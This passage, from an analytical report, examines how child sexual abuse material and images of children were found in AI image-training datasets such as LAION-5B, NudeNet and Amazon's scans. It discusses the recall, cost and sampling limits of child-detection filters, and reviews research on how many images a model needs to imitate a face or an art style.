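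LAION worked with C3P, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and Thiel to identify the links. It had computed exact hashes of the images in early 2023 to protect the dataset from tampering, so it could compare these hashes with its partners' lists without opening any links.

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
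| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The lists overlap, so the matches come to 2,236 different links. LAION also removed links from a list of 399 supplied by Human Rights Watch. The links on that list led to lawful pictures that might reveal private information about children.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to potential CSAM known to its partners, because many of the links were probably dead by then, and says this refutes claims that there were many thousands. This is fair for material that its partners knew about and that exact hashes could detect, but the figure is a poor guide to the total. The lists from two charities, C3P and the IWF, had 16 million entries together but produced at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links LAION removed. At least 1,089, almost half, were found only because of Thiel's much shorter list. His team had also looked for altered copies and unknown images, and outside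 organisations verified many of the new candidates. None of the lists could reveal abuse images that neither Thiel nor the charities had found.

LAION says that the overwhelming majority of the hash matches had p_unsafe scores above 0.99 and that the lowest score was 0.95, although its own log records 92 samples from Thiel below 0.95. Stability AI's cut-off of 0.1 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 would therefore have removed nearly all the known CSAM from the training data, and the looser cut-off of 0.98 for version 2.1 would probably have removed most of it. Version 1.5 had no such cut-off. Thiel said that most of the CSAM his team found had scores above 0.9, and that the early models were trained on such images.

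### NudeNet and Amazon

Thiel had scanned only LAION-5B, so other collections could easily contain the same kind of material. One such collection was NudeNet, which developers use to train nudity filters and which consists of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, reports in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that it found nearly 680 images in NudeNet that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims.

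That is about one image in 1,000, a far higher concentration than in LAION-5B, as expected for a collection made up largely of sexual pictures. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 projects C3P examined more closely, 13 had used the images themselves and 29 had used only the finished classifier or model. Researchers who used the images, some of whom were trying to make AI safer, may have stored abuse images on their own machines without knowing it. The count of abuse images is a minimum, because C3P searched only for material it already knew.

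*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in The Star in January, reported that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before, and that most came from Amazon's scans of training data. An Amazon spokesperson said the company had deliberately used an over-inclusive threshold for hash matching, which produced many false positives.

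Amazon reported 1,098,047 possible CSAM images and videos found in public web data in 2025. In April, Amazon (2026) told the US Senate that human reviewers had confirmed 4,376 of them, or about one in 250, and that it had retracted the rest. Amazon's settings therefore caused most of the apparent surge of CSAM in AI training data.

The false alarms did almost no harm to the model, since a developer with billions of images can spare a million. But NCMEC had to deal with a large number of reports that were nearly all wrong. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon now has people review such detections before it reports them.

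The 4,376 confirmed cases do not show how many abuse images Amazon's scan missed, and the company did not say how much data it had searched. Comparing Amazon with other developers is also difficult. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they had found and reported potential CSAM in their training data, while Anthropic said it had made no such reports. NCMEC received only a handful of reports from companies other than Amazon. Their data may have been cleaner, or they may have used stricter settings or scanned less.

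### Reasons for removal that do not depend on learning

It is unclear whether Stable Diffusion learned anything from the CSAM in LAION-5B. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) suggested that a small number of such images might be enough for a model to create many more. Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, says more cautiously that the images probably had some influence, but that their number doesn't necessarily mean they drastically changed what the model could do, because it could already combine the concepts of children and sexual activity. If that is right, deleting every abuse image from the dataset would have left much of the danger in place. The report also says that repeated copies are a separate problem because they reinforce the images of particular victims, which is the risk of memorisation.

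Even if a model learned nothing from the child abuse images in LAION-5B, a developer who downloaded the dataset would still have had them on its disks. According to Thiel's report, having the dataset "implies the possession of thousands of illegal images". Thiel told Hendrix that it is unclear how the law treats someone who holds a thousand such images by accident among nearly six billion, because legislators had more intentional conduct in mind. That uncertainty concerns the penalty for unwitting possession and does not permit anyone to keep the images once they know about them.

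Sharing the data does harm too. Everyone who downloads the images makes another copy, and each copy can reach people looking for this material. This harms the children in the pictures, many of them now adults, whether or not a network learned from the images. "That's another slap in the face to victims," Lloyd Richardson, C3P's technology director, said in paNOW's *‘Slap in the face’* (2023) when he learned that images of Canadian victims were in the dataset.

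So the argument from rarity does not apply to CSAM. The acceptable number of remaining images is zero, so the formula for the recall a filter needs gives 100%, which no detector achieves. A developer can still check every image against lists of known material, use classifiers and human reviewers to look for new material, and delete whatever turns up later. A learning threshold might justify spending less on filtering out a painter's style, but it can't justify keeping a photograph of a crime against a child. Later experiments measured such thresholds on models trained on LAION data.

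Deleting an image from the training data is also only part of what the victims need. NCMEC uses reports to trace where an image came from, have it taken down and alert the police. Amazon's original reports contained almost no information about where the files came from, and an NCMEC official called them "inactionable". The images could therefore stay on the web after Amazon had removed them from its training data. Amazon has since given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images where it had them.

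Models already trained on the data are harder to deal with. Thiel's report recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had safety measures. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that Runway, which had worked with Stability AI, removed version 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the summer of 2024. By then users had built thousands of other models on it, by Thiel's estimate, and the removal did not affect the copies on their computers.

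## Finding every image of a child: error rates, cost and what a sample can prove

Child-safety groups ask developers to keep pictures of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content, because a model might combine ordinary photographs of children with adult pornography. Developers must first find those pictures, and current software misses at least one in 17 of them.

### The recommendation and the pledges

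In April 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human, an organisation that promotes responsible technology, published recommendations they had written with several AI companies. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) asks developers of open-source models to make their best efforts not to train on both images of children and adult sexual content, because a model can combine the two. According to the document, this should hinder both people who prompt a model for abuse images and people who fine-tune it first. The rule is firmer for models that make people look younger, whose training data should contain no adult sexual content. The document also warns that too much cleaning could weaken a model at unrelated tasks.

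A developer can comply by removing either sexual images or images of children. Stability AI had removed sexual images, but Creţu and colleagues chose to remove images of children because "person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". But children may still be hard to detect. Metaphysic, which makes AI-generated video for film studios, uses software to keep sexual content and images of children apart in its training data. According to *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), the company says that its detectors for sexual content are around 95% accurate and that its age-estimation tools generally do worse.

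Thorn (2024) listed nine companies that had signed up at the launch: Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Polgar (2024), in *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*, counted Amazon as a tenth. Invoke, which sells image-generation software, had joined by 2025 (Thorn, 2025).

The companies made different commitments. They could commit to a set of general principles alone, or also to the detailed recommendations. The relevant principle covers only "addressing the risk" of having children alongside adult sexual content, without specifying a method. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* goes further, committing the company to separate the two in the training data of its image, video and audio models. Meta (2024) committed to the principles "to be applied as appropriate". Runway,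 which is not among the eleven, says its own approach "closely aligns" with them (McDowell, 2026, *Our Approach to Child Safety*).

In the first annual progress report, Google and Meta described how they remove CSAM from training data, but their entries on training data don't mention separating children from adult sexual content. Mistral AI reported removing all nudity, which would also separate the two, although it had no image generator of its own. Thorn did not check these accounts. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year, concluded that removing CSAM from training data "isn't enough" and that more companies need measures against composition.

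### Two hand-labelled test sets

To measure a detector's recall, researchers need images whose correct labels they already know. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) presents such a set, drawn from CC3M, a Google collection of 3.3 million web images with unusually clean captions. About 2.27 million of the images were still online when the researchers downloaded the collection in September 2024.

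Only about 5% of the captions contained a word such as "baby" or "girl", so labelling images at random would have wasted most of the effort. Kireev and colleagues first ran YOLO-11, a program that recognises objects in images, and kept the 42% of images in which it found a person. They drew 10,000 of these at random, and two of the researchers labelled them all.

The labellers counted anyone who looked under 18 as a child, including in drawings and statues and when only part of the body was visible. When in doubt, they chose whichever answer seemed more likely. This definition covers more than most earlier test sets, which contain only faces. Creţu and colleagues adopted the same definition because a model might learn the shape of a child's body from a sculpture and combine it with the look of human skin.

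The two labellers found a child in 1,675 images and none in 8,262. They couldn't agree on the remaining 63 and left them out of the tests. Some of their first disagreements were oversights, such as one labeller missing a child in the background.

Creţu and colleagues labelled a second set in the same way, using 2,000 images from LAION-Face, a collection of web images in which software had detected a human face. Of these 2,000 images, 237 show children, 1,748 do not, and the labellers disagreed on the other 15.

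### Captions, pictures and both

Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 detectors on these sets. The cheapest ones search captions for certain words. Searching for "child" and "children" alone found about 11% of the images of children in the CC3M set. A list of 556 words and phrases found 57%, but only when the program also accepted matches inside longer words. With that setting, it matched "celebration", which contains "brat", and wrongly flagged a quarter of the images without children. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, found 58.8% by reading the captions, with far fewer false alarms.

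Better analysis of captions would not find many more images of children, because many captions never mention the child. In the CC3M dataset, Kireev and colleagues found a picture with children whose caption was about a humpback whale washed up on a beach.

Most programs that detect children in pictures look for faces and estimate their age. The best one tested on the CC3M dataset, a research model called cvut_001, found 67.5% of the images of children. Kireev and colleagues tried to find more of them with Amazon's commercial Rekognition service by raising the age below which a face counted as a child's. Recall rose from 64.1% to 84.5% but could go no higher, because Rekognition found no face in the other 15.5% of the images of children. At that setting, it also flagged 72.1% of the images without children.

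LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, did much better on this set. Creţu and colleagues asked it whether each image contained a child, and it found 87.9% of the images that did. Unlike an age estimator, it doesn't need to find a face. On LAION-Face, where nearly every picture shows a face, Amazon's service found 86.1% and LLaVA-7B found 80.2%. A general web collection is closer to CC3M in how often its pictures show a face.

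Checking both the picture and the caption, and deleting the image if either indicated a child, gave the highest recall. The table lists the detector with the highest recall in each group.

| Test set | Detector uses | Best detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| CC3M | image | LLaVA-7B | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| CC3M | both | LLaVA-7B and the long word list | 93.9% | 35.0% |
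| LAION-Face | caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Face | image | Amazon Rekognition | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | both | Amazon Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3 | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The best result Creţu and colleagues highlight is 93.9%, though a version of LLaVA built on a different language model reached 94.0%, which is essentially the same.

Gaining the last few points of recall meant deleting many more harmless images. When the long word list matched only whole words, LLaVA-7B had a recall of 91.5% and a false positive rate of 18.5%. Accepting matches inside longer words raised these to 93.9% and 35.0%. In the test set, that means about 40 more images of children caught and about 1,360 more harmless images deleted. The looser matching removed 28% of the images of children that whole-word matching had missed and 20% of the harmless images it had kept. Deleting a fifth of the remaining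 images at random would have caught a fifth of the missed images of children, so the looser matching was only slightly better than chance.

A concurrent study by Caetano and colleagues reported 99.0% recall for a similar question-answering model. Creţu and colleagues think that figure may be too high, because the study did not count drawings of children and tested only images whose captions contained words related to children.

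### What the filter left, and what it cost

Creţu and colleagues then filtered both collections with LLaVA-7B and the word list combined. This deleted 27.2% of the images in CC3M. By their estimates of prevalence and recall, only about a quarter of the deleted images showed a child.

After filtering, at least 9,800 images of children remained in CC3M. The true number may be higher because the estimate assumes that YOLO-11 found every person. In LAION-Face, where the same filter had a recall of only 87.3%, about 519,000 remained. Filtering reduced the share of images showing children from about 7% to 0.6% in CC3M and from about 12% to 2% in LAION-Face. Models trained on either filtered collection could still generate images of children, though less readily than before filtering.

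The researchers did not use the most accurate detector on LAION-Face because they estimated that Amazon's and DeepSeek's services would cost $23,400 and take many years, since DeepSeek limits how fast customers can send requests. They instead ran LLaVA-7B on their own hardware. Labelling the 34.3 million images took nine days on eight A100 data-centre graphics processors (72 GPU-days), while training a low-resolution image generator on the unfiltered collection took five days on four A100s (20 GPU-days).

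At the same rate, processing 2.3 billion images, about the size of the English part of LAION-5B, would take roughly 4,800 GPU-days, or 13 years on one GPU and five days on a thousand. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, it would cost about $230,000, which a large developer can afford but a university group usually cannot. The two commercial services would cost about $1.6 million at the LAION-Face rate, and Creţu and colleagues estimate that sending requests one at a time would take 476 years. Having people look at every image would cost far more, since at five seconds each it would take about 1,700 people a year.

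### The same filter on 2.3 billion images

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from the benchmark. If 7% of the 2.3 billion images show a child, as in CC3M, the collection contains 161 million images of children. A filter with a recall of 93.9% would catch about 151 million of them and miss about 9.8 million. If it deleted the same share of the collection as it did in CC3M, it would also remove about 470 million images without children.

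Now suppose that a model needs 500 images to learn a concept, a number of the size that Verma and colleagues found for faces and art styles. The filter leaves almost 20,000 times as many. To get down to 500, it would need a recall of

1 − 500 / 161,000,000 = 99.9997%

The detector could miss at most one child in 322,000, whereas the best one in the benchmark missed about one in 16. Even the 99.0% that Caetano and colleagues reported would leave 1.6 million images.

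The result for a rare concept is very different. If 5,000 images in the collection show a particular illustrator's work, a filter with 90% recall is enough. If only 400 do, the developer needs no filter. When a filter is used for a concept this rare, false positives are the bigger problem, since a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless images would delete 23 million of them to find a few thousand drawings.

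If the learning threshold were a share of the dataset instead of a count, the relevant figure would be 0.6%, the proportion of the remaining dataset that the 9.8 million images make up. The benchmark cannot show whether the threshold is a share or a count, but it shows that none of the detectors tested could reduce the number of images of children to below a few hundred.

### How precisely the recall is known

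The 93.9% is an estimate based on the 1,675 images of children in the CC3M set, of which the filter caught about 1,573. Another random sample would have given a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that covers the true value for 95% of samples. Creţu and colleagues don't report one for their recall figures, but the standard Wilson formula gives the following ranges.

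| Filtered collection | Images of children tested | Recall | 95% confidence interval | Images of children left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 1,675 | 93.9% | 92.7% to 95.0% | 8,100 to 11,800 |
| LAION-Face | 237 | 87.3% | 82.5% to 91.0% | 370,000 to 715,000 |

These ranges treat the number of images of children before filtering as known, though it is also an estimate. In the example with 2.3 billion images, the first range corresponds to between 8 and 12 million images of children left after filtering. Each percentage point of recall in this example amounts to 1.6 million images.

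The intervals don't account for two other problems. Creţu and colleagues chose the best of more than 20 detectors using the same images on which they measured its recall, and recall measured this way is usually a little too high. LLaVA-7B had also trained on part of CC3M, including 1,983 of the 10,000 test images. When the researchers repeated the test without those images, recall stayed within two to three percentage points. They found this reassuring, and it is for ranking the detectors, but it is less so for estimating how many images of children remain, because a recall three points lower would mean about 50% more missed images.

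Even a perfect score on these sets would prove little about a threshold of 500. A detector that caught all 1,675 children could still have a true recall as low as 99.8%, and at that rate it would miss about 290,000 images in the large collection. On the set with 237 children, a detector with no misses could have a true recall as low as 98.7%.

### How many images to check

A developer can also have people check a random sample of the filtered collection for children, without measuring the filter's recall. If they find none, a formula called the rule of three gives an upper limit on how many images of children remain in the collection.

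Let q be the fraction of the filtered images that show a child, and n the number of images checked. The chance of finding no child at all is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If this chance is below 5%, finding none is good evidence that the true fraction is smaller than q. Setting the chance to 0.05 and solving for small q gives q ≈ 3/n, so we can be 95% confident that the true fraction is at most about 3/n. OpenAI checked 1,024 images for GLIDE and found no people, which rules out only fractions above about 0.3%, or about 880,000 images in 300 million.

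To show that at most 500 images remain out of N, the developer needs 3/n to be no larger than 500/N, so

n = 3 × N / 500

For 2.3 billion images, this means checking 13.8 million without finding a single image of a child or making a labelling error. For the filtered CC3M, which has about 1.65 million images left, it means checking about 9,900. Kireev and colleagues labelled roughly that many by hand, so the test is feasible for a collection of this size. The filtered CC3M would fail it, because a sample of 9,900 should contain about 59 images of children.

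The formula does not include the concept's original prevalence, so verifying that an unfiltered concept is rare takes as many images as verifying that a filter has worked on a common one. A developer who believes that only 400 pictures in 2.3 billion show a certain illustrator's work, and that no filter is necessary, would need the same 13.8 million random images to prove it. Searching the captions for the illustrator's name is much quicker, but it finds only the pictures whose captions mention the name.

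Good filters will also often fail the test. If 250 images remain, half the permitted number, a sample of 13.8 million has a 78% chance of containing at least one of them, and the developer then has to draw a larger sample. Allowing for one hit requires a sample of about 21.8 million images.

At five seconds an image, ten people could check 13.8 million images in about a year. It would take twenty people if two looked at each image. A large company could pay for that. It could reduce the work by setting aside every image in which software finds no person, which was 58% of the images in CC3M. But the proof would then depend on that software. If it missed one in a thousand images of children, 161,000 of them would never be checked.

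Labelling errors are harder to deal with. Two careful labellers could not agree on 63 of the 10,000 pictures of people in the CC3M set, even after discussion. At the same rate, a collection of 2.3 billion images would contain about 6 million such pictures, many of them presumably of people who could be 17 or 19. The number of images of children that remain could then be 500 or several million, depending on how the labellers decide the doubtful cases. The count is much better defined for a named person or a particular logo.

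### Why the misses resemble each other

In practice, an image of a child that one detector misses is more likely than average to be missed by the next, so combining detectors helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, five detectors that each caught 93.9% of the images of children would together miss fewer than 140 out of 161 million.

In tests by Kireev and colleagues, two detectors tended to miss the same images of children, even though one used captions and the other used faces. DeepSeek-V3, given the captions and the researchers' prompt, found 45.9% of all images of children but only 31% of those that Amazon's service had missed. The pair's combined recall was 75.3%, compared with the 80.6% expected if their errors were independent.

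Amazon's service tended to miss children who faced away from the camera, whose faces were very small, or who appeared in drawings. The language model could find some of them when the caption mentioned a child. Neither could find a child whose face was hidden if the picture's caption was about something else. Such pictures are probably hard for most detectors.

A developer therefore can't check a filtered collection by running the same detector again, since the filter has already removed every image the detector recognises. A second detector will find some of the images of children that the first one missed, but it will also miss some of the same ones. Having human labellers check a random sample avoids this problem, provided they don't overlook the same small figures in the background.

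The images that the detector misses resemble each other, so if it rarely recognises one kind of picture, such as children seen from behind, almost all pictures of that kind could stay in the collection.

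## The imitation threshold: how many images of a face or style a model needs

The calculations so far have assumed that a model needs a few hundred images to learn a concept. That range comes from *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025), which puts the number at 200 to 700, depending on the model and on whether the concept is a face or an art style. Verma and colleagues call this number the imitation threshold. The figures are from the December 2025 version of the study, which was first posted in October 2024 under a different title.

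### The ideal experiment and its price

To find the threshold for Johnny Depp's face directly, a researcher would train the same model repeatedly on different numbers of pictures of him and look for the smallest number that makes him recognisable. Trying every number up to 100,000 would take 100,000 training runs. Verma and colleagues estimate that halving the range at each step would take 16. The researcher would train with 50,000 pictures first, then with 25,000 if Depp was recognisable or 75,000 if he wasn't, and so on. At $600,000 per run, a published estimate of Stable Diffusion's training cost, that comes to about $10 million for one face.

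The researchers compared how well one finished model draws different people. In Stable Diffusion's training data, they found about 3 pictures of Samara Joy, 273 of Jillie Mack, 3,000 of James Garner, 10,000 of Stephen King and 90,000 of Johnny Depp. If the model draws people with few pictures badly and people with many pictures well, the count at which its drawings improve is an estimate of the threshold. The estimate applies to celebrities' faces in general and can't give the threshold for Depp in particular.

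### How the substitute works

Verma and colleagues collected four sets of 400 names: celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. Each name is one concept. The celebrities range from people with no pictures in the training data to Donald Trump, with about 362,000.

To count the pictures of a person, the researchers searched the captions for the name and downloaded up to 100,000 matching images. Some captions name a person who isn't in the picture, including some that name Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother. So they gathered up to ten reference photographs of each person, checked them by hand, and kept only training images with a face that closely matched one of them. On average, 60% of the images whose captions named a concept also showed it. For artists, one program discarded images that were not artworks and another discarded works in other styles.

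For names with fewer than 100,000 matching captions, the researchers counted only the pictures they could still download. About a quarter of the images were no longer online by then, so a count of 399 may mean there were about 540 pictures at the time of training.

Next, they had the model generate 1,000 images of each concept, 200 for each of five prompts, such as "a photorealistic close-up photograph of X" or "a painting in the style of X". They chose prompts that differ from the training captions to make the model less likely to reproduce a training image.

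The researchers used a face-recognition network to turn each face into a list of numbers, then compared the generated faces with the training faces by cosine similarity, which is near 0 for strangers and 1 for identical pictures. The imitation score is the average similarity between the generated faces and the ten training pictures they most resemble. Stable Diffusion draws Samuel L. Jackson as bald and middle-aged, but his training photographs show him at various ages and with different hair, so comparing against all of them would understate the likeness. For artists, the researchers used a similar network that compares styles.

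Facenet, an early candidate network, had trouble telling apart people within some demographic groups, which distorted those groups' scores. The researchers tested eight networks on 60 celebrities of different skin tones and genders before choosing one with small differences between groups.

Finally, they sorted the 400 names by number of training pictures and searched for the place where the scores jump. Their algorithm, PELT, divides a sequence into stretches, each with its own constant average. In its usual form, it chooses the cuts that minimise

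sum of (score − average of its stretch)² + β × number of cuts

where β is a penalty that prevents too many cuts. The first cut is the imitation threshold.

### The thresholds they found

Where possible, the table gives each threshold from both the 2024 and 2025 versions, in that order. The earliest model, a latent diffusion model (LDM) that preceded Stable Diffusion, appears only in the 2025 version.

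| Model | Training data | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | LAION-400M | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION2B-en | 364, then 399 | 234, then 284 | 112, then 304 | 198, then 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION2B-en | 364, then 371 | 234, then 302 | 112, then 302 | 198, then 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B | 527, then 617 | 369, then 385 | 185, then 330 | 241, then 292 |

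Most figures changed modestly between versions of the paper, but the threshold for classical artists in Stable Diffusion 1 nearly tripled. The newer figures are averages over 1,000 random subsets of the names, which probably explains part of the change. In 2024 the algorithm found two jumps for classical artists in Stable Diffusion 1.1, at 112 and 391 images, and the new figure lies between them. The first version of the paper also concluded that models cannot imitate concepts with fewer than 200 images, although three of its thresholds for classical artists and two for modern artists were below 200.

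The thresholds also depend on which names are in the sample. For Stable Diffusion 1.1, Verma and colleagues report thresholds of 399 ± 85 images for celebrities and 284 ± 87 for politicians. A developer could treat either figure as "a few hundred", but not as a precise limit.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 needed more images than version 1. The researchers suspect that its different text encoder is the reason, because all five releases of version 1 share an encoder and have nearly the same threshold for politicians (234 to 252 in the original calculation). But those releases also share their training data, which could explain the similarity instead. Stability AI's filter for sexual images may also have contributed. The researchers counted pictures in all of LAION-5B, so if the filter removed some ordinary photographs of celebrities, the model learned from fewer than they counted.

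The table offers a little evidence on whether the threshold is a count or a share of the dataset. LAION2B-en is nearly six times as large as LAION-400M, so a fixed share would make its thresholds nearly six times as high, but they are lower. The models also differ in other ways, so an experiment with controlled data is a better test.

### Whether people see the same threshold

Fifteen people rated 100 generated pictures of 40 celebrities from 1 to 5 for their likeness to real photographs. Half of the celebrities had image counts below the threshold and half above it. Verma and colleagues counted a rating of 3 or more as successful imitation, and the threshold matched the raters' judgments for 33 of the 40 celebrities (82.5%). A single expert judged 20 art styles from five pictures each, and the threshold matched the expert's judgments for 19 of them (95%). The imitation scores also ranked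 the pictures much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.85 for faces and 0.91 for styles, where 1 means an identical order.

These results show that the scores measure something people can see, but they are weaker evidence for the exact thresholds. The celebrities' image counts range from zero to hundreds of thousands, so most celebrities in a random selection will be far above or below 399. A threshold of 250 or 700 might have matched the raters' judgments almost as well.

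### Testing the assumptions

The substitute works only if the names in a set are interchangeable, so that Johnny Depp with 273 pictures would score about as well as Jillie Mack does. To test this, Verma and colleagues compared pairs of names whose counts differed by fewer than ten. The average difference in score ranged from −0.0088 to 0.0023 across the sets. But the average would be close to zero even if individual pairs differed widely, because positive and negative differences cancel. Many pairs must also consist of two obscure people who both score near zero. The gap between celebrities and politicians in the table suggests that faces are not fully interchangeable.

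The researchers also assumed that no other factor, such as similar concepts in the data, distorts the relation between count and score. They tested this experimentally by choosing ten people who became prominent after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained, including Javier Milei and Vivek Ramaswamy, and fine-tuning the model on 50 to 800 pictures of each. They added random LAION images to bring every training set to 10,000 images and trained on each image once.

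The average score reached 0.26 at 250 pictures, matching the average for politicians above the threshold in the original model, so the researchers took 250 as the threshold for fine-tuning. They call it very close to the 234 they had calculated for version 1.4. The newer table has no figure for that version, but gives 284 and 302 for closely related models, which are further from 250.

Another problem with the comparison is that the 0.26 is an average over everyone above the threshold, including politicians with many thousands of pictures, who tend to score highest. In fine-tuning, 250 pictures were enough to match that average. With 150 pictures, fine-tuning gave a score of 0.19, while two celebrities with about 170 pictures in the original training data scored only 0.01 and 0.04. Each picture seems to improve the likeness more in fine-tuning than in the original training, so the agreement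 between 250 and 234 may be partly luck. The experiment does show that adding pictures of a person improves the likeness when nothing else about the person changes.

### When a count is wrong

The researchers counted 172 pictures of Thandiwe Newton in LAION2B-en, well below the threshold for celebrities, yet Stable Diffusion generates recognisable images of her, with a score of 0.26. For most of her career she went by Thandie Newton, and a search for that spelling finds another 12,177 pictures. The text encoder represents the two names almost identically (a cosine similarity of 0.96), so a prompt with one spelling uses what the model learned from the other.

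A developer who searched only for "Thandiwe Newton" would find 172 pictures and conclude that she needed no filter. Deleting them anyway would remove only 1.4% of the total. A full-name search can also undercount an artist's pictures. Gustav Adolf Mossa has 19 pictures under his full name and 15,850 under "Mossa".

Verma and colleagues found that every name with a low estimated image count but a high imitation score had many more images than estimated, mostly because of aliases. This supports the threshold, since none of these people was rare in the training data. However, they looked for aliases among the names that didn't fit the threshold. Names that did fit may also have uncounted images, in which case the true thresholds are higher than the table suggests.

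Captions can also omit the person pictured. The researchers ran face recognition on 100,000 random LAION images, looking for the ten celebrities with the most pictures. It matched 120 faces, only six of which had captions naming the person. The researchers describe the omissions as small because they divide them by all 100,000 images. For Abraham Lincoln this gives 0.051%, but Verma and colleagues calculated in 2024 that the same rate would mean 1.17 million uncounted pictures of him in the full dataset, compared with about 71,000 that they had counted.

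Some of those matches may be mistakes, and the sample is hard to reconcile with the caption counts. Based on the count of 362,000 pictures for Donald Trump, about 16 in 100,000 images should show him with a caption naming him, but the researchers found none. The test doesn't establish that counting captions is reliable. A picture whose caption doesn't name the person can't teach the model to connect the face with the name, but it may still help the model learn the face.

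### Why some pictures teach more than others

Verma and colleagues assumed that every picture of a concept contributes equally. To test this, they drew 20 random samples of 400 pictures from a larger pool for each of five politicians, and fine-tuned the model separately on each sample. The scores varied little, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03 around averages of 0.30 to 0.38. But random samples of this size contain roughly the same mixture of good and bad pictures, so they would give similar scores even if half of the pictures contributed nothing.

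The exceptions the researchers found suggest that some pictures help a model learn a face far more than others. Cacee Cobb has 706 pictures in the training data, more than the threshold, but the model draws her poorly. She is alone in only six of them. Sofia Hellqvist is alone in 67 of her 1,296 pictures, and Charli D'Amelio in 82 of 472. When a caption names one person and the picture shows several, the model cannot easily match the name to the right face. Group photographs could explain about 20% of the cases in which a person had many pictures but a low imitation score. The researchers found no common cause for the rest.

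The same effect may explain why politicians have lower thresholds than celebrities. Among people with fewer than 1,000 pictures, politicians had about twice as many pictures of themselves alone as celebrities did.

This is partly good news for filtering, because the model probably learns least from the small or half-hidden faces that a detector tends to miss. But a private person whose pictures are mostly captioned portraits might become recognisable from fewer images than a celebrity who usually appears in groups.

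The training method also affects how much a model learns from the same images. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) compares ways of giving rare concepts more weight during fine-tuning. On the same selection of common and rare concepts, ordinary training had a success rate of 33.3%. Weighting by frequency raised it to 49.3%, and the paper's own method raised it to 65.7%. A threshold measured with one training method may therefore be too high for another.

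### A step or a slope

PELT is a change-detection algorithm designed to detect steps, so even if the scores rose smoothly from the rarest name to the most common, it could still divide the slope into flat stretches and report the first cut as a threshold. The 2024 version also lists later cuts. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the second was at 8,571 pictures for celebrities and 4,688 for politicians, so the likeness evidently kept improving long after the first threshold.

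A broader study found a slope. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) examined 4,029 concepts, including objects, places and activities such as goldfish, abbeys and brushing teeth. They counted the training images in which both the caption and the picture showed each concept, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Ten were CLIP models and 24 were image generators. Performance followed a logarithmic rule:

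performance ≈ a + b × log(number of images)

Under this rule, going from 100 images to 1,000 improves the result as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, and learning doesn't suddenly begin at any particular number of images.

For CLIP, the relation held even after Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images. Their evidence on generators is less directly relevant to filtering. They scored generated images for attractiveness and for how well they matched the prompt, and an attractive portrait of the wrong person can still score well for attractiveness. They also averaged scores over groups of concepts with similar counts. If each concept had its own sharp threshold, some at 100 images and others at 1,000, the averages would still form a smooth slope.

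The fine-tuning experiment by Verma and colleagues allows a more direct check, because it measured likeness and varied the number of pictures of the same people. These are the average scores at each doubling.

| Pictures of the person | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average imitation score | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

Each doubling adds between 0.05 and 0.09, close to what a logarithmic rule predicts, with no unusual change around 250. The figures are averages over ten people, so individuals could still have sudden jumps at different points, but the averages show no sign of a jump at a shared point.

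The scores from the original training look more like a threshold. They are close to zero for celebrities with few pictures and begin to rise only after a few hundred pictures. A score that stays flat and then rises gradually would fit both this pattern and the later cuts. The imitation threshold would then mark roughly where the rise becomes noticeable.

If likeness improves gradually, the threshold also depends on how strict the observer is. The researchers required a similarity of 0.46 to accept that a training photograph showed a given person. By that standard, the fine-tuned model failed on average even with 800 pictures. The human raters accepted a looser likeness. A private person's friends might recognise a face that strangers comparing it with photographs would not.

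A developer can still use a threshold if imitation increases gradually with the number of pictures, but needs to leave a margin below it. If imitation began abruptly at 399 pictures, a filter that left 390 would work as well as one that left none. On the fine-tuning curve, however, halving the number of pictures lowers the score by only about 0.07, so a filter would have to leave far fewer than 250 to make the likeness disappear. For someone as widely photographed as Johnny Depp, a filter would have to remove about 99.6% of the pictures of him just to get below 399.

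### Repeated and altered images

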